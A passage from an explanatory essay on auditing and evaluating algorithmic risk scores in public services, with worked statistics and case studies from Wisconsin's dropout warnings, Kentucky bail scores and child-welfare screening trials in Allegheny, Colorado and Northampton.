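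Planting errors in the algorithm's advice and checking whether reviewers catch them is more informative than measuring how often reviewers agree with it. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but a careful reviewer of a very good algorithm would also agree with it almost always. Planted errors can distinguish that reviewer from someone who approves everything. The auditor should plant them rarely, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will be more alert than usual, and must make sure that no real patient's treatment depends on a planted case.

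The last test is to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims and patients appeal 200 of them. The auditor draws 200 of the other 99,800 at random and gives the full files to independent clinicians, who don't know what the algorithm recommended or what the insurer decided. She mixes in some approved claims so that the clinicians can't guess the decision. Two clinicians should read each file separately, because some disagreements will reflect reasonable differences in medical judgement.

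If the clinicians conclude that 60 of the 200 refusals were wrong, the error rate is about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 24 to 36 per cent. That would mean nearly 30,000 wrongful refusals, of which successful appeals could have revealed at most 200. CMS could settle much of the argument about WISeR by publishing an error rate estimated this way for each contractor.

The people who run these tests should not be paid out of the savings from refusals. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) proposes nurse-led audit teams for the algorithms used in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses would at least know what a plausible file looks like and how long it takes to read. The 60 patients in the example should get their treatment, or be reimbursed if they paid for it themselves. If many of their cases involve the same condition,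 the insurer should search the remaining 99,600 unappealed refusals for it.

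## Studying the system after it is in use

A trial or an audit shows how a system worked during the months it covered. Staff, applicants and records keep changing afterwards, and the system itself causes some of those changes. In Kentucky, judges changed how they set bail after the state made risk scores compulsory in 2011, but they gradually went back to their old habits, which a six-month study would not have shown.

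### Why early results go out of date

Some models are trained on data that is already years old when they are first used, because the outcome they predict takes years to appear. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later pupils had not yet reached graduation (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*).

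When the system compared a pupil who would graduate on time with one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly 80 per cent of the time, below an earlier estimate of 86 per cent. The difference may reflect drift, a change over time in the people a model scores or in how their records relate to their outcomes. The earlier estimate may also have been too optimistic.

People also adapt to a score. If outreach workers in the hypothetical city learn that ambulance calls raise an applicant's score, some will advise clients to call an ambulance more readily. Calls will then be a less reliable sign of how ill someone is.

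The changes that are hardest to handle come from the system's own decisions, which shape the records analysts use to retrain it. Without a flat, 55 of the city's 100 highest-scoring applicants would end up in an emergency ward. Suppose the city houses all 100 and only 10 are admitted. Of the 900 people it refuses, 145 are admitted, or 16 per cent. If analysts retrain the model on all 1,000 records without including who got a flat, it will estimate a 10 per cent risk for people like the top 100, compared with 16 per cent for everyone else. Next year it will put them at the bottom. Training only on the people who were refused doesn't solve the problem, because those records include nobody like the top 100.

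Investigations can produce the opposite error. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants are overpaid in each of two equally large districts. An agency checks 120 claimants in the first district and finds six overpayments, then checks 80 in the second and finds four. A model that learns from the number of findings will rate the first district 1.5 times as risky as the second. If the agency then makes all 200 checks in the first district, it will find ten overpayments there and none in the second, which seems to confirm the model. Checking a few randomly chosen claimants in both districts each year would reveal the mistake.

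### What to log

For every case, an agency should record the score as staff saw it on the screen, the decision, any reason for departing from the default, and the outcome. Researchers could study Allegheny County's faulty scores only because they could compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

The log also needs to record the model's version, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. A score of 18 on Allegheny County's tool changed meaning when later versions stopped predicting new reports about a child. The county made that change because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

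Agencies most easily forget to record what help a person received. Wisconsin's education department gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on a warning and did not systematically collect data on how schools responded, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Even if graduation rates had clearly improved, the department couldn't have told other schools which kind of help to copy.

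### Choosing a comparison group

A log records what happened to people under the system, but not what would have happened without it. The agency needs a comparison group to estimate that, and creating one is much easier at launch than afterwards.

| Design | Who provides the comparison | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged rollout | Offices still waiting for the score, in an order drawn at random | The comparison ends when the last office gets the score |
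| Random withholding | A random share of cases that staff decide without the score | Some people go without a score that might have helped |
| Cases near a cutoff | People just on the other side of it | Only a few cases are close enough, and the result may not apply to the rest |
| Before and after | Earlier cases, ideally alongside a type of case that the score never affects | Other things change at the same time |

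A staged rollout is often the easiest design to defend, because every office eventually gets the score. But if the last office gets it after a year, the agency can't use the rollout to tell whether the score's effect fades in the third year. To find out, it would have to keep withholding the score from a small share of cases.

Technical faults sometimes create a comparison group. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large American county where a constraint in the case-management system affected whether hotline staff could see the score. An agency that logs each outage needs little extra work to compare decisions made with and without the score, but the comparison is only fair if outages don't happen mainly on busy nights or with unusual cases.

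### Pupils on either side of Wisconsin's cutoff

Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoff design. Wisconsin labelled a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating on time, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. A pupil with a predicted chance of 0.754 was therefore labelled high-risk and one with 0.756 moderate-risk, although they were practically alike. If the label led schools to give useful help, pupils just inside the high-risk group should have graduated more often than those just outside it.

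The system was good at ranking pupils. About 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. Labelling pupils high-risk raised their on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent range ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The data covered about 215,000 eighth-graders, but the estimate used only the 1,888 who were close to the high-risk cutoff and in districts that used the system.

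Despite this result, the warnings may have raised graduation rates. The data are compatible with a gain of five points, which would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also measures only the effect of the label. If schools helped moderate-risk and high-risk pupils equally, the system could have raised graduation without producing any difference at the cutoff.

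The stronger criticism is that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and within a school, data on individual pupils added little to the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues argue that directing help to pupils by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a more practical way for officials to improve graduation. The argument depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

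### Kentucky's fading effect

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* uses more than a million criminal cases to study what happened after Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions. The law significantly changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

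The changes then wore off. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson attributes this to judges returning to their previous habits. An agency should therefore plot the effect month by month, because a five-year average would hide both the early rise and the later decline.

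A separate Kentucky programme automatically released some people accused of low-level offences without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme reduced total hours in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. The 0.7-point rise in rearrests was not statistically significant. The programme covered different defendants, so these results don't allow a fair comparison between automatic rules and scores. But automatic releases continue even if judges lose interest in them, so a bad rule would persist as well as a good one.

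### Allegheny County's two evaluations

Allegheny County planned its evaluation unusually early. It invited bids in December 2015 and gave Stanford University the contract in early 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The hotline began using the scores that August.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 34,000 from after it. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. The accuracy of these decisions rose at first, but part of the gain later faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. At the launch, the county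 also lowered the age below which a home visit was compulsory from seven to four, so the score may not explain all of these changes.

The second evaluation was harder because the county had replaced the model and the pandemic had begun. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared children from October 2019 to March 2021 with children from 2015 and 2016. As a check, they looked at reports of suspected abuse that the county must investigate by law. Staff don't use the score for these reports.

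Removals from home within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points where staff used the score and by 1.5 points where they didn't. If both would otherwise have changed equally, the score and the policies that came with it account for

−2.7 − (−1.5) = −1.2 percentage points.

Without the second group, the county could have claimed the whole 2.7. Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because the pandemic may have affected the two kinds of report differently. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also say they can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of the policy changes.

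Different methods have also produced opposite results in the same county. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the agency opened cases for a smaller share of investigated families after the change. According to Allegheny's own review, a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and co-authors found a larger share. The review suggests the result may depend on the period and method chosen. A randomised trial would have avoided much of this disagreement.

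### Random assignment in two more counties

The trial by Fitzpatrick and co-authors that the pandemic disrupted was a year-long randomised trial of a similar score, which began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. Some teams had access to the score, and the county told them to look at it only after their first discussion.

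The score changed the decision in only two cases. When it matched the team's view, workers treated it as confirmation. They found mid-range scores useless, and when they disagreed with a score, they usually attributed the difference to information the model lacked. In one case, a team chose not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Their reasons were often sensible, but a tool is unlikely to change decisions if staff consult it after making up their minds. Eiermann and colleagues think this may explain why the main trial found only modest effects.

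The trial also shows why a study should keep each family in one group. Douglas County randomly assigned teams, not families, to see the score, so a team with the score could review a family's first report and a team without it could review the second. In the other Colorado trial, run by Grimon and Mills, each household kept its original assignment.

Suppose using a score lowers the rate of serious harm from 10 to 8 per cent, and harm depends on the most recent decision about a family. If 40 per cent of families are reported again and the agency assigns them to a group again each time, half of those families, or 20 per cent of the total, will switch groups. The rates in the two original groups will then be 9.6 and 8.4 per cent, so the measured effect will be 1.2 points instead of 2.

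*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score alongside the usual records for a random subset of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Providing the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

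Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but part of the fall could come from the placements, since children who have left home are less exposed to harm there. Removal can also hurt a child, and a count of later reports doesn't measure that. Still, a score seems to have improved children's outcomes in two randomised studies, this one and the Colorado trial that found fewer injuries.

### How many cases a study needs

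Serious harm is fairly rare, so a study needs many cases to detect a change in it. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a score lowers the rate from 10 to 8 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the score does nothing, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (its "power"). With rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases it needs in each group is

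*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent targets. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per group. A county with 1,000 suitable cases a year would need more than six years to fill both groups.

Small changes to the design make a large difference.

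| Study | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fall from 10 to 8 per cent, two equal groups | 3,200 per group |
| Fall from 10 to 9 per cent, two equal groups | 13,500 per group |
| Fall from 10 to 8 per cent, but a fifth of families switch groups | 8,900 per group |
| Fall from 10 to 8 per cent, with whole offices assigned instead of cases | 9,600 per group |
| Fall from 10 to 8 per cent, with the score withheld from only a tenth of cases | 19,300 in total, of which 1,900 go without the score |

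The fourth row assumes 100 cases per office and a correlation of 0.02 between outcomes in the same office. Cases from the same office tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The number of cases needed rises by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02, or about three.

A small agency can pool its data with other agencies that run the same trial. It can also measure something more common than harm, such as whether investigators found a problem, though this would be a proxy. Or it can study the decisions themselves. The Douglas County transcripts covered only 207 reports, far too few to measure injuries but enough to show that teams seldom changed their minds. If staff ignore a score, the agency doesn't need 6,400 cases to conclude that the score isn't helping much.

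### People the agency refused, and results by group

The people an agency refuses tend to disappear from its records, so it needs another source to learn what happened to them. Grimon and Mills used hospital records in their trial. Allegheny's evaluators counted new reports about children whom the county had decided not to investigate. New reports are easier to obtain than hospital records, but they miss any child whom nobody reports again.

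The hypothetical city could match its 900 refused applicants to hospital records. Suppose it traces 800 of them and finds that 120 were admitted to hospital. The admission rate is 15 per cent among those it traced, but could be anywhere from 13 to 24 per cent among all 900, depending on how many of the missing 100 were admitted. People who leave the city or die are hard to trace and may have fared worst, so the city should publish the range as well as the 15 per cent.

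Agencies should check results by group as carefully as averages. Wisconsin's scores exaggerated nearly everyone's risk of dropping out, but less so for non-white pupils, so by that measure the system was more accurate for them. Yet among pupils who really had an 80 per cent chance of graduating on time, the system predicted a chance of about 35 per cent for white pupils and about 60 per cent for non-white pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the highest predicted risk first would have reached the white pupils sooner. An agency that compared only the size of the errors would have missed this, so it should also check whether people with the same score in different groups go on to have the same outcomes.

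The agency should repeat the comparison every year, because a gap can open after launch, as the faster fading for Black children in Allegheny suggests. Rates for small groups will be unstable, so the agency can combine several years of data for them. It should still report the counts behind each rate so that readers can see how uncertain it is.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a system is running, the people who bought it have a reason to interpret doubtful results kindly. An agency can limit this by writing down before launch which results will lead it to repair or withdraw the system. The city might adopt rules like these:

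| Result | What the city must do |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed scores don't match scores recalculated from the original records | Stop showing scores that day and reopen the decisions they affected |
| The average of an input, such as ambulance calls, shifts sharply | Find the cause before retraining |
| People with the same score have clearly different admission rates in different groups | Correct the model or change the target variable |
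| The study reaches its planned size without showing a worthwhile gain | Withdraw the score |

The last rule determines in advance what to do with a result like Wisconsin's. On the same data, the dropout warnings would fail a rule that withdraws a system unless it has shown a gain, but pass one that keeps a system unless it has shown harm. Requiring a gain makes more sense for a system that is expensive or burdens people, while requiring only that no harm has been shown might do for a cheap one that only offers help.

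Frequent checks also raise false alarms. If the city tests for harm every month at the 5 per cent level, and each month's data are separate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Testing at about 0.4 per cent each month would lower that chance to 5 per cent, but the city would take longer to notice real harm. Software faults don't need a statistical test, and the city should act on them immediately.

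Publishing the plan makes it harder to change quietly. The American Economic Association's public trial register, the AEA RCT Registry, had an entry for Grimon and Mills's trial by August 2020, three months before the trial began, and it shows later edits to the entry. Agencies should also set a date for the results. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* gave mid-2020 as the expected date for findings from that county's trial, but the version of the findings that Allegheny's review cites is from 2023.

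The full report should come out along with any summary. Allegheny County publishes both, and readers can see that they differ in tone. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports suggestive evidence that the racial difference in removals had disappeared entirely. The evaluators' own summary says that racial differences generally narrowed but did not disappear, and that some longer-term ones widened.

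Agencies seldom seem to withdraw a tool because of their own monitoring, though Amsterdam did so after Smart Check's live pilot. More often, outsiders force the decision, as courts did with SyRI and Robodebt. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports that parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised to block an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Wisconsin's system ended in 2023, the year the critical study appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the study was the reason.

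It is only practical for an agency to withdraw a system if staff can still do the work without the score. The agency should keep the old procedure written down and have staff use it regularly, which they will already be doing if it withholds the score from some cases. It should also decide what it owes people who were refused a flat by a faulty system, since switching the system off doesn't reverse those refusals.

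### Withholding a score or launching it untested

Withholding a score from half the families in a study can seem cruel if the score might protect a child. Suppose a county has 6,400 cases a year and using the score lowers the rate of serious harm from 10 to 8 per cent. In a one-year trial that withholds the score from half the cases, 64 people would suffer serious harm that the score would have prevented.

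But the county doesn't know this beforehand. If the score instead raises the rate from 10 to 12 per cent, launching it for everyone harms 128 people a year, and without a comparison group the county may never find out. Let *q* be the chance that the score is the helpful kind and 1 − *q* the chance that it is the harmful kind. Over five years, launching it for everyone prevents, on average,

640(2*q* − 1)

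cases of harm. A one-year trial, followed by four years of full use if the score helps and none if it doesn't, prevents

64(2*q* − 1) + 512*q*.

The immediate launch is better only if *q* is above 0.9. This assumes that the trial's result is correct and that the county would never detect the harm otherwise, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. The county would still need to be very confident, and the results elsewhere don't justify that. Scores seem to have helped in Northampton and in one Colorado trial, but the effect in Kentucky faded, and the judge in Wisconsin's bail trial made no fewer mistakes.

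People in the comparison group still get the ordinary service, with the same staff handling their reports under the previous year's procedure. Getting consent from each family is difficult because a family under suspicion has little real freedom to refuse and hotline staff can't wait for an answer. The county should therefore get approval from its elected council and an ethics board, announce the trial publicly, and let an independent group stop it early if one arm is clearly doing worse.

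Some critics would object to the comparison itself. In discussion groups that Allegheny's review describes, parents, lawyers and social workers suggested that the money for predictive models would do more good if the county gave it to families. A trial that compares the score only with the old procedure can't test this suggestion. A county could test it by adding a third group of families who receive the money, though the trial would need many more cases.

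Withholding a score from staff becomes harder to defend once a trial has shown that the score helps. The county will still need some comparison between cases handled with and without the score, because the staff and the population will change and the trial's results will go out of date. It could withhold only middling scores, which the Douglas County teams found least useful, and always show staff the very high ones.
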